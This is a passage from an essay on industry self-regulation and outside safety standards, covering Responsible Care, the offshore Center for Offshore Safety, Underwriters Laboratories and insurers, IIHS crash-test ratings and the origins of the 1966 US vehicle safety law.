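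Barnett and King argue that this happened because companies talked to the public more. The first part of the code required plant managers to tell their neighbours about the risks and respond to their worries. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said afterwards that he no longer had his old fears, though he still expected accidents. People who already know that a plant sometimes leaks learn little from the next leak, so they are less likely to demand new rules for every plant in the country. Investors then have less reason to sell the shares of other chemical companies, even if no plant pollutes less.

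Barnett and King did not observe this mechanism directly, and something else may have calmed investors around 1990. They did check whether fading memories of Bhopal could account for the change, but the time since the disaster did not explain it.

If outreach works this well, it also weakens the motive for policing. In the invented example of the reactor operators, one firm's shortcut saved it $10 million but cost the other firms $24.5 million a year in expected losses, so they had reason to stop it. If good public relations cut the damage to their reputation to a tenth, their expected loss falls to $2.45 million. The industry as a whole then gains from the shortcut, even after counting the firm's own expected loss of $2 million, although the danger to the public has not changed. King and Lenox make a similar point about fishermen, who cannot protect their livelihoods by persuading people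 that there are plenty of fish. A trade association, however, can protect its members by changing what people think of them.

### Bringing in outside certifiers

The association later strengthened the programme, partly thanks to outsiders. When Lenox's findings drew attention in 2002, the programme's defenders replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an independent auditor. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Producers wrote the norm, but independent researchers supplied the evidence that it was failing, which they could do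 only because the government made companies publish their emissions. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

Certification does not seem to have made a measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at members' plants and other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made the same comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants, and its estimate was also statistically insignificant.

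Serious accidents are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement. The emissions result is harder to explain this way. A likely reason for it is that certifiers were checking companies' management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company sets a pollution target and reviews it every year, even if the target is easy to meet. Independent checking makes it harder for companies to lie about compliance, but it doesn't make a weak standard stricter.

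### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people, seriously injured 17 and spilled about 5 million barrels of oil, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recount that only weeks earlier, in a survey of crew at Transocean, the rig's owner, about 46 per cent of respondents thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. INPO's inspectors are supposed to notice this sort of problem in nuclear plants.

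The presidential commission that investigated the spill considered INPO as a model and recommended that the oil industry create its own safety body. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe the recommended model as Responsible Care, which would have been a much weaker model than INPO. They also objected that, at the time of the recommendation, there was no statistical evidence that Responsible Care or any similar programme reduced accidents. The industry later founded the Center for Offshore Safety.

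The Center and INPO differ most plainly in coverage. Nuclear utilities must join INPO to get their mutual insurance. The National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, reviewed offshore safety in 2023, 13 years after the blowout. They found that not all companies were taking part in the Center, according to the summary in Oilwoman Magazine's *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico*. Any losses from staying out had not been enough to bring every company in.

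The review considered the Center an effective place for companies to share good practice and safety information, a service INPO also provides for its members. But it found little evidence that the industry was working together on its safety culture. Some operators and contractors were deeply committed to reducing the risk of a major accident, but no industry-wide commitment was visible. The offshore industry also had no equivalent of INPO's accreditation of training, and the review was still calling for industry standards on education, training and proof of competence for people in safety-critical jobs.

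According to the review, the industry had overall become better at measuring and managing the risk of a major accident since 2010, though progress lagged in some areas. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the Center, because the government reformed its own oversight in the same years.

Offshore oil comes closest to testing whether INPO's model works outside nuclear power, but the industry never fully copied it. We therefore can't tell from the Center's modest record what an offshore INPO that included every company would have achieved. The record is better evidence of how hard it is to create such a body. Most nuclear utilities had joined INPO within a year of Three Mile Island, but oil companies responded far less strongly to the worst offshore disaster in American history, even after a presidential commission recommended one.

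## Insurers and product certification from Underwriters Laboratories on

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. It built a certification system on laboratory tests, such as whether a wire overheats. These tests checked something more definite than Responsible Care's auditors did when they checked whether a chemical company had a management system. When UL certifies that a product meets a written standard, the maker may put UL's label on it. UL never made the wires, fire doors or extinguishers it tested, so its early work is a good candidate for a norm set by outsiders.

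### From a world's fair to a label

The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago had miles of new electrical wiring in halls faced with jute and plaster. The companies due to insure the fair considered refusing, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories. Chicago's insurers sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for a board of fire insurers in Boston. Merrill had already urged that board to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the board had turned him down. In Chicago he followed the fire patrols around the site and reviewed the wiring, the exhibits and the alarm system. The insurers wrote the policies, partly because of his inspections.

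UL Research Institutes' *Our History* states that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. According to the authorized history, electrical fires persisted but stayed small. A fire in the cold storage building killed twelve firemen that summer, and an investigation faulted the design of the building's smokestack.

Some of the electrical manufacturers at the fair asked Merrill how to confirm that their products were safe. With support from fire insurers and a few of these manufacturers, he opened a bureau above a fire patrol station with $350 worth of equipment. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture. The next year his team ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The bureau incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901.

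UL published its first standard in 1903, for the tin-clad fire doors used in warehouses, schools and hospitals. The standard is still active, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023). A published standard let manufacturers read the requirements before designing a product, instead of learning about a fault from a test report.

Testing one sample shows little about the quality of later units, so in 1906 UL started a label service that inspected products at the factory. Its inspectors worked from a handbook written for each product, checked batches of finished goods, and tested every section of fire hose. By the early 1920s UL had inspectors in 68 cities visiting thousands of factories, and in 1923 it was issuing about 50 million labels a month, as many as in all of 1915.

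UL also rejected many products. In 1916 only about half of those submitted passed. Makers paid whether or not their products passed, and UL would not act as a consulting engineer for makers whose products failed, although many of these products needed only minor changes before a second test. By contrast, the chemical industry's association expelled no members in the first decade of its code.

### How a test result changed a design

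No law made manufacturers send Merrill their products. A label affects a product's design only if someone whose decision matters to the manufacturer asks for it, and insurers were the first to ask. UL sent its favourable results to the insurance organizations that subscribed to its bulletins, and an insurer could then charge more for a building with unapproved equipment or refuse to cover it. In 1911 UL's new council of outside experts resolved that rubber-covered wire was acceptable only if it had met the label service's requirements, according to UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Taps Into Council Expertise to Pursue Safety Mission*. Many members of UL's early councils were prominent insurance men. A wire maker who stayed outside the service now risked losing customers whose insurers wanted the label.

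Building codes gave many of these standards legal force. Under a 1914 agreement, UL judged whether devices were suitable, while the insurers' national board and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a membership body that writes fire codes, divided the remaining work. Cities then adopted the codes, and their inspectors could refuse to approve buildings that did not comply. Cheit (1990) compares private and government rules in *Setting Safety Standards* and concludes that many standards called voluntary are in fact coercive.

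Retailers added commercial pressure. J. C. Penney, for example, wrote private safety standards into its purchase orders, so a factory that ignored them could lose a national chain as a customer. Cheit reports that people in the trade commonly said nobody could market an electric appliance in the United States without a UL listing. Even a manufacturer indifferent to UL's opinion had to consider its customers, their insurers and the local electrical inspector.

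Automatic sprinklers are the best early example of a report changing a product. Merrill, UL's founder, recalled that manufacturers whose sprinklers he had criticized in his first sprinkler report came to see him and began making the improvements it indicated. He had feared that engineers in the East would attack the report. His account may be generous to UL, but it is plausible because factory owners had good reason to choose sprinklers that their insurers trusted.

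It is much harder to show how many fires or deaths UL prevented. In a 1922 speech, Alvah Small, a UL vice-president, put the country's fire losses for 1921 at nearly $500 million and complained that they were still growing. UL had been testing for 27 years by then, but Americans had also wired a great many homes in that time, so the losses might have been far higher without UL. UL Standards & Engagement cites an NFPA figure that a working smoke alarm reduces the risk of dying in a fire by 51 per cent. That is evidence for alarms, and nearly every state's building code requires certified ones, but the figure does not compare certified alarms with uncertified ones.

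### What a premium discount can do

An invented example shows the insurers' motive. Suppose a $100,000 building has a 1 per cent chance of burning down each year, so the insurer's expected loss is $1,000 a year. If approved wiring cuts the chance to 0.6 per cent, the expected loss falls to $600, and the insurer can take up to $400 off the yearly premium without losing money. If it offers a $300 discount and the approved wiring costs an extra $1,500, the owner recovers the extra cost in five years and the insurer gains $100 a year. Owners start asking electricians for approved wire, which gives manufacturers a reason to design wire that passes the tests.

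In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, charge less than its rivals and still make a profit. Offering a discount instead lets customers skip precautions that are unusually expensive for them. If rewiring an old building would cost $10,000, its owner can pay the full premium instead, whereas a uniform legal rule would force him to rewire. In a shorter version of the argument for the Cato Institute, they add that insurers advise customers and fund research, and that they helped develop many of the standards that later became fire codes.

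Insurers may also count losses that the person taking the precaution would ignore. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter for finding stolen cars. Because thieves don't know which cars have one, each transmitter protects other people's cars too, and insurers often take 20 per cent off the premium for owners who install one. Similarly, if a fire in the invented building would also do $50,000 of damage next door, and the same company insures both buildings, approved wiring saves that company another $200 a year. It can then offer up to $600 off, more than the wiring is worth to the owner alone.

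However, an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it covers. The authorized history acknowledges that UL, the fire insurers and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos saved lives by resisting fire, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining, making or removing it. Fire insurers paid for burnt buildings, so they had little reason to investigate lung disease.

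### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Without insurance, the owner of the hypothetical building would bear the extra $400 a year in expected losses from worse wiring, but with full cover at a flat price he bears none of it. A discount for approved wiring therefore restores an incentive that the insurance had removed. This is the central objection of sceptics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who argue that most of what looks like private regulation is only insurers limiting a problem that insurance creates. On this view, the fair comparison is between what the owner does when insured and what he would have done uninsured.

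Under that test, insurance reduces harm only if something else was already keeping people from taking enough care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several things that could do so. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has a commercial interest in the question, although he states that the company did not fund the research. One possible cause is that a firm, like a small reactor start-up, has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. If an insurer has promised to pay more than the firm could, it will want to charge for the risk or reduce it. Other possible causes are that firms expect a government rescue or are overconfident. For example, if the owner of the invented building believes that his yearly risk of fire is a tenth of what it really is, he will value the better wiring at only $40 a year, while an insurer that has paid for hundreds of fires will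 estimate the risk more accurately.

Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that do not arise from a product in a customer's hands. He expects less from insurance against small risks and product accidents, because buyers already have reason to avoid a brand that hurts them. UL mostly tested products, but this reasoning applies less when buyers cannot recognize a bad product, and few people in 1900 could judge the wiring inside a wall. Trout includes such gaps in buyers' knowledge among the problems that insurers might correct.

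The insurer must also be able to see and influence the risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that health insurers pay for many injuries from dangerous products but rarely know which products their customers own. A manufacturer's liability insurer can examine the design, the suppliers' parts and the quality controls. Their strongest example is workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. American states require employers to buy it, and insurers adjust each employer's premium to its injury record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this pricing has made workplaces safer, especially at large firms, but concede that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

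An insurer that inspects thoroughly has higher costs and may lose customers to a rival that asks fewer questions. A shared laboratory partly solves this problem because all the insurers can use its results. Another solution is a specialized insurer owned by its policyholders, like the nuclear operators' NEIL. Trout regards this arrangement as the best one for some catastrophic risks.

### Why cyber insurance is harder

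Insurers have had more trouble with computer security than with wiring. Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after an attack on its computers or the theft of its data. Attackers, unlike fires, adapt when a company improves its defences, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Many losses can also occur at once, because one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of policyholders in a day, whereas a wiring fault endangers only nearby buildings.

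Trout notes critics' complaints that some insurers charged too little to win customers, and that others encouraged box-ticking or hiding information to avoid liability. Cyber insurance is prone to both box-ticking and hiding information. Insurers often rely on questionnaires about an applicant's security, and a company can answer correctly and still be easy to attack. After a breach, a company's lawyers have reason to keep the investigators' findings out of written reports, because customers who sue could demand to see them. As a result, other companies do not learn how the attackers got in. UL, by comparison, printed reports of electrical fires and accidents in its newsletter.

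Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. When claims from these attacks rose sharply around 2020, many insurers raised their prices and began to require precautions such as a second proof of identity at login. So insurers can spread a precaution that is cheap and easy to check, at least once they are losing money. It is far less clear that they can tell a well-defended company from one that has merely bought the required products. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on this experience in 2025 to argue that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent.

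### Who pays Underwriters Laboratories

UL's independence became less clear-cut once manufacturers were paying it. It separated its finances from the fire insurers' national board in 1917 and then relied on fees from manufacturers. Both sides had wanted some distance. A representative of the board worried that manufacturers' lawsuits over UL's decisions on wire, hose and acetylene equipment would involve the board, and Merrill complained that the board's publicity exaggerated its contribution. In 1943 a federal court agreed with the tax authorities that testing for public safety was a business, not a charity.

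Charging manufacturers whether their products pass or fail removes the most obvious temptation, which is to sell passes. But a manufacturer that dislikes a strict laboratory can take its next product elsewhere, since other laboratories also test against UL's standards. The main check on leniency at UL is that its label loses value if insurers and inspectors stop trusting it. This check works best for defects that show up quickly and visibly, such as a bad fuse, because a defect that takes twenty years to cause harm would do much less damage to the reputation of the laboratory that missed it.

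Manufacturers also gained a larger role in writing the rules. When Cheit wrote in 1990, UL's own engineers developed its standards, while committees drawn largely from industry wrote the standards for gas appliances. UL's standards now come from technical committees whose members include manufacturers, academics, government agencies and non-profit groups. Tesla, for example, has sat on committees for electric vehicles, solar panels and energy storage. Manufacturers like Tesla know things about batteries that an outside engineer may not, but they also have to pay for any requirement the committee adds.

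Cheit found in his case studies that government standards tended to be stricter, but that private standards were sometimes surprisingly strict too, partly because engineers brought their professional values to the work. Private bodies often stepped in early and kept revising their standards, while government agencies were more likely to write a single rule after a disaster and leave it alone. UL had more than 500 published standards in force, while the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973, and courts had struck down several of those. But most of the private committees had no genuine consumer representatives, and the private bodies were reluctant to address how people misuse products.

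UL's testing arm, now called UL Solutions, became a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2024. A separate non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes the standards and kept control of the company at the time of the sale. The non-profit therefore gains when manufacturers buy more tests against its standards, which gives it a reason to want more standards, though not necessarily weak ones.

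UL is still an outsider in that it does not sell the products it certifies, but producers now pay for the system and help write its standards. Producers still do not control enforcement. UL cannot stop anyone from selling an uncertified heater, but insurers, cities and retailers can each make it hard to sell, and none of them needs the manufacturer's consent.

### The vote on plastic conduit

The best-known case of producers capturing a safety code involved NFPA, not UL. NFPA's members include manufacturers, insurers, firefighters, labour and government officials, so its codes are closer to joint norms than UL's early standards were. Many states and cities adopt its National Electrical Code as law. The code permitted builders to run wires through steel tubes, or conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked NFPA to approve plastic as well, and one of NFPA's expert panels agreed.

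The proposal then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and independent sales agents to fill the meeting with new NFPA members whose only function was to vote against plastic conduit. The proposal lost, and NFPA's board rejected an appeal.

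Indian Head sued under antitrust law. The jury awarded it $3.8 million before the tripling that the law provides, according to Judge Lumbard of the federal appeals court. The trial judge set the verdict aside, reasoning that because governments routinely adopt the code, Allied's campaign deserved the same protection as lobbying a legislature. The appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by seven votes to two. The justices held that NFPA was a private association and that some of its members could profit by restraining competition. Allied was liable even though it had literally complied with NFPA's voting rules.

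The steel makers captured the vote to keep the code strict, because excluding plastic protected their sales. Some of them may have sincerely doubted that plastic was safe, but the people they brought to the meeting had not come to weigh the evidence. Indian Head eventually won because the state punished the abuse, but the Supreme Court ruled eight years after the vote. UL had no members, so nobody could have packed its meetings in the same way. A manufacturer would have had to influence UL's engineers or, today, its committees.

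### New York's battery rule

In March 2023 New York's city council voted unanimously to make a set of private standards legally binding. Anyone who sells, leases or rents out a powered mobility device in the city, such as an electric bicycle or scooter, must now have an accredited laboratory's certificate that the device meets UL's standards. Brady, in *129 Years*, called the law an important safety milestone. He heads UL Research Institutes and chairs the board of the standards body, so he has an interest in the law's success.

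Insurers had less influence over these devices than over building wiring. A delivery worker who buys a cheap electric bicycle may have no fire policy on which an insurer could offer a discount, and if the battery catches fire in his apartment, much of the loss falls on his neighbours and their landlord. The city, however, could penalise the shop directly. Its law covers only sales and rentals, so it does not affect the uncertified batteries that people already had at home. The council could act without its own battery laboratory because UL had already written the tests.

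## Insurer-funded crash tests and published ratings

UL's label depends on manufacturers submitting their products, but American car insurers judge cars without the makers' cooperation. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a laboratory that buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publicly rates each one good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Unlike UL's label, these ratings let buyers compare cars that are all legal to sell.

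Three insurance associations, representing 80 per cent of the American car insurance market, founded IIHS in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. At first it only supported other organizations' work on road safety. It became a research body under William Haddon, a doctor who became its president in 1969. He had been the first federal highway safety chief after the vehicle safety law of 1966. Most safety work until then had tried to prevent crashes, but Haddon wanted to reduce losses by any means that worked, including cars that helped people survive a crash. IIHS opened its own test centre in Virginia in 1992 and issued its first crash ratings in 1995.

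The four questions have simpler answers for IIHS than for UL. IIHS writes the tests. The evidence comes from federal records of fatal crashes and from a sister institute that collects claims data from insurers with over 85 per cent of the market. Insurers fund the work, and contributed $600 million from 1999 to 2024, or about $23 million a year. The main sanction is that a carmaker may lose sales if it gets a bad grade.

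### How a car gets its grade

IIHS starts designing a new test by asking how people are still getting hurt in cars that pass the existing ones. In January, for example, it launched a new whiplash test, four years after retiring the old one because nearly every car earned a good rating (IIHS 2026). Insurance claims showed that people in those cars were still injuring their necks, and more often in some models than in others. Engineers tested the seats of 36 models at three speeds and built the new test around the dummy measurements that matched the pattern of claims.

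IIHS mostly picks models that sell well, PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reported, and it buys versions with typical equipment. It then crashes the cars and publishes their ratings. Of the first 18 small SUVs in the whiplash test, four earned a good rating and three a poor one.

After publishing its ratings, IIHS waits for makers to redesign their cars. The 1997 Pontiac Trans Sport was among the worst performers in the first frontal test, and its maker used the results to improve a later minivan, which earned a good rating. Some redesigns come much faster. By 2022 every automatic braking system did well in IIHS's tests at up to 25 mph, so the institute raised the speeds to between 31 and 43 mph, according to CBS News. Only three of the first ten small SUVs passed. Less than a year later, 22 of 30 vehicles passed, according to Cars.com's *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention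 Test*.

IIHS does not need the maker's permission or design files. It buys cars "just like an ordinary consumer" (IIHS, *About our tests*), so a maker cannot refuse a test or supply a specially strengthened car.

Many makers cooperate anyway because they want the grades. A maker can ask IIHS to test a car that is not on its schedule and reimburse IIHS for the vehicle. For some tests IIHS also accepts the maker's own results, under the rules in *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024). The maker must supply video, photographs and the readings from the dummy's sensors. A company with no record at IIHS can submit results for only one test, and only after the car has done well in a related crash test at IIHS's own laboratory. The arrangement reduces openness somewhat, because nobody else can recheck the detailed data, which IIHS destroys once it has settled the grade.

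### The small overlap test

By about 2010 nearly all new cars earned good ratings in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. People were still dying in frontal crashes, so IIHS studied real crashes of cars with good ratings. Only 6 per cent of the occupants had been in full-width collisions like those in the government's test, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes*. About a quarter of the crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers were small overlaps, in which only a front corner of the car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle.

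A small overlap crash, in which only a front corner hits, is dangerous because it misses the crush zones that absorb the impact. These sit mainly in the middle half of the front end. The force instead goes into the front wheel and suspension and can drive the wheel back into the driver's footwell.

In 2012 IIHS began running cars at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlapped 25 per cent of their width on the driver's side. Engineers measured how far the structure pushed into the cabin, read the sensors in a dummy the size of an average man, and checked how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. Greasepaint on its head and knees showed what they had struck.

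Only about 10 per cent of the early vehicles earned a good rating, and 40 per cent were rated poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. By 2023 almost every vehicle earned one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

Drivers seem to have benefited modestly. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. For cars rated acceptable, the reduction was 11 per cent, so the step from acceptable to good made hardly any measurable difference.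 Federal data do not identify small overlap crashes, so the 12 per cent is an average over all frontal crashes. The benefit is probably larger in small overlap crashes, which the test imitates.

### Strengthening only the tested side

IIHS had tested only the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side, only one did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have received a poor one, because its structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Two of the SUVs looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. Others looked symmetrical but crumpled more on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's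 side.

This is designing to the test, which means improving what the tester measures and leaving the rest alone. Makers had some justification, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But over 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014 alone. In *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, a study of 12 makes, Luu concludes that only Volvo had taken small overlap crashes seriously before IIHS began grading them, although researchers had known about the danger since the 1990s. Volvo had been running its own small overlap tests.

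Luu's ranking of carmakers is less reliable, because IIHS usually crashes only one car of each model. It crashed the Dodge Dart twice because the cameras inside lost power the first time, and the driver's door tore off its hinges only in the second crash.

The lopsided SUVs show that ratings can be a poor guide to overall safety, but they are also the best evidence that ratings change designs. If cars had improved only because engineering was advancing or because buyers wanted safer cars, makers would have had no reason to favour one side. Countries that drive on the left run IIHS's older 40 per cent test on what is the passenger's side in the US, and many models sell worldwide. When IIHS ran that test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, both did well. So makers had often protected passengers only in the type of crash that someone tested on that side.

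IIHS began grading the passenger's side in 2017, and most vehicles now earn a good rating there too. It had already used a neater solution for roofs, choosing at random which side to crush so that makers had to strengthen both (Mays, *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*). Random choice makes it harder to design a car just for the test, but it does nothing about types of crash the programme leaves out, as it did small overlaps until 2012.

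### Did the ratings save 48,352 lives?

In June 2026 IIHS estimated, in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026), that improvements in its front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The paper attributes just over half of these to the original frontal test and 18,224 to the side test, which began in 2003. It attributes fewer than 4,000 so far to the small overlap tests.

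For each test, the researchers compared death rates per registered vehicle in cars with a good rating and in cars with any lower one. They then asked how many people would have died each year if the share of good cars on the road had stayed where it was at the start. The formula is

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G),

where F is the number of deaths that year, E is the reduction in the death rate that comes with a good rating, G is the share of good cars that year and G₀ is the share at the start.

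Suppose, with invented figures, that cars rated good have half the death rate of other cars, that their share of all cars has risen from 20 to 80 per cent, and that 600 people died this year. With no good cars, 600 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 1,000 people would have died. With 20 per cent good cars, 900 would have died, so by this formula the ratings saved 300 lives.

This assumes that makers would never have built a larger share of good cars without the ratings, which is hard to believe. If the share in the example would have reached 50 per cent anyway, 750 people would have died without the ratings, and the number of lives credited to them falls from 300 to 150. If half of the improvement in every test would have happened anyway, the total of 48,352 falls to about 24,000. That would still be a great many lives, but the data don't establish the right fraction.

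Carmakers were also under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which had published its own crash-test ratings since the late 1970s and tightened its rules on side impacts and roofs while IIHS was testing the same things. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting only cars with front airbags and, once the relevant federal rules had appeared, only those with side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. They also point out that about 90 per cent of the vehicles IIHS had rated were already good in its side test when NHTSA added a tougher side test for 2012 models. This timing supports their case for side impacts, but it doesn't rule out that makers would have strengthened their cars for other reasons.

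Official figures assign credit differently. A 2024 NHTSA report, which Schumacher and colleagues discuss, estimated that half a century of vehicle safety technology saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. Apart from the first years of the government's own ratings, it credited no lives to any ratings programme, because it had already counted the improvements under the technologies. If a side airbag saves a driver, that life can be credited to the airbag, a federal rule or a published rating, so adding the totals together would count the same driver more than once.

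IIHS is also judging its own work, in a preprint that had not yet been submitted to a journal. Its announcement, *IIHS crashworthiness tests save nearly 50,000 lives since program’s launch*, values the lives saved at $538 billion and claims a nearly 900-fold return on the insurers' $600 million. That ratio leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger structures and what buyers paid for them, so it measures the return on the insurers' money rather than the return to society.

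Independent work supports one part of the estimate. A car with a good grade might have a low death rate only because careful people buy it. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, Harless and Hoffer (2007) largely avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same model that had different grades but probably similar buyers. They found that IIHS's frontal test predicted the risk of death in passenger cars, but not in trucks. Trucks with the worst rating had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best, according to VCU News' *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007).

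Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS results, especially for trucks, because few models had been through its test more than once. Their data also stopped at the 2001 model year, before the side and small overlap tests existed. An earlier IIHS study, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005), found a clear overall trend towards lower risk in better-rated vehicles, but not in every group of vehicles. The frontal grades therefore seem to reflect real differences in safety between cars, but this doesn't settle whether the grades caused all the improvement. The SUVs with lopsided protection are better evidence on that question than the total of lives saved.

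### Bumpers and roofs

Insurers fund IIHS, but they cannot make carmakers respond to its ratings. In the 2000s IIHS graded cars by the cost of repairing them after bumps at 3 and 6 mph, which mattered to insurers because they pay for many of the repairs. When midsize cars did badly in 2007, General Motors replied that the tests were not really about occupant safety, Insurance Journal (2007) reported. This was true, because serious injuries are uncommon at such speeds.

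Two years later the Mazda 6 was the only car in a group of midsize models to be rated even acceptable, with an average repair bill of $871, according to Claims Journal (2009). Mazda had made its bumpers wider, taller and higher off the ground, so engineers could solve the problem. But only three other cars had done as well under the same test, and the Ford Fusion had slipped from marginal to poor, Automotive Fleet reported. Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years* says the repair bills outraged people but had little effect on which cars they bought. Makers therefore did little, and IIHS turned to other tests. An earlier round of bumper tests had been more successful, leading by IIHS's account to the first federal bumper standard.

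Ratings may also have less influence on carmakers when the harm falls on people outside the car. IIHS researchers have found that vehicles with tall or blunt front ends are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit. Buyers themselves benefit little from choosing a lower, sloping front, so a bad grade for the front end might not reduce sales much.

For roof strength, a federal standard eventually replaced much of the role of IIHS's ratings. IIHS began its roof test in 2009 and rated a vehicle good if its roof could bear four times the vehicle's weight before crushing by five inches. It stopped in 2022, explaining that nearly all vehicles were earning good ratings and that a new federal standard was similar to its own requirement. Schumacher and colleagues repeat this explanation, but elsewhere in their paper they place the federal requirement in the low range of IIHS's marginal grade. If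 that placement is right, a maker could now weaken its roofs considerably without breaking the law, and IIHS would no longer be publishing a grade to warn buyers. A clear advantage of the federal standard is that it also binds the makers of expensive niche models that IIHS rarely tests.

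## Auto safety advocates and the 1966 US vehicle safety law

Every company that sells new cars in the United States must meet federal safety standards because Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The people who pressed for the Act included doctors, a few government officials and a young lawyer named Ralph Nader, none of whom built cars. They forced binding standards on an industry that wanted to keep setting its own. But they wrote little of the first standards, most of which came from the government's rules for buying its own cars. Those rules drew on much work by the industry's engineers.

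### Cars before 1965

For decades, American road safety campaigns mostly urged people to drive better. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) recounts how carmakers went further, arguing that because bad driving caused accidents, a car had to be safe in normal use but did not have to protect anyone in a crash. The public and the courts accepted this with little question.

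Some doctors who saw the injuries expected large numbers of accidents whatever drivers were told, and asked for cars that would hurt people less. Research at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory then identified the steering column as one of the parts where a new design would prevent the most deaths and injuries. In a frontal crash, a rigid column can crush the driver's chest, while a column that collapses under load absorbs some of the force. By the time the government proposed to require collapsible columns, manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing them, mainly at a division of General Motors (GM).

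The carmakers had also begun to hire safety staff. GM set up a safety department in about 1950 and Chrysler in about 1952, and Ford appointed a safety engineer in 1955. Robert McNamara, then Ford's assistant general manager, believed that the industry had a responsibility to deal with accidents and that the government might intervene if it did not.

In 1956 Ford advertised the "Exclusive New Lifeguard Design" of a car with several safety features. In *A Moment in Time*, a federal history of the Act, Weingroff (2021) says that the model didn't sell and that the industry then dropped safety from its advertising. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, which led to the saying that Ford sold safety while Chevrolet sold cars, according to The Detroit Bureau, a trade publication. Bunch and Kubacki more cautiously report that it is hard to tell whether carmakers gained from selling safety, and that some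 authorities disagree with the industry's view that they did not.

Chevrolet's lead does not show whether the campaign hurt Ford's sales, since nobody knows how many Fords would have sold without it. Buyers in 1956 also had no independent crash ratings to check Ford's claims against. But carmakers believed that talk of safety depressed sales and that customers would not pay for safer designs, and they acted on that belief. When safety conflicted with styling, they nearly always chose styling.

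### Nader, Ribicoff and General Motors

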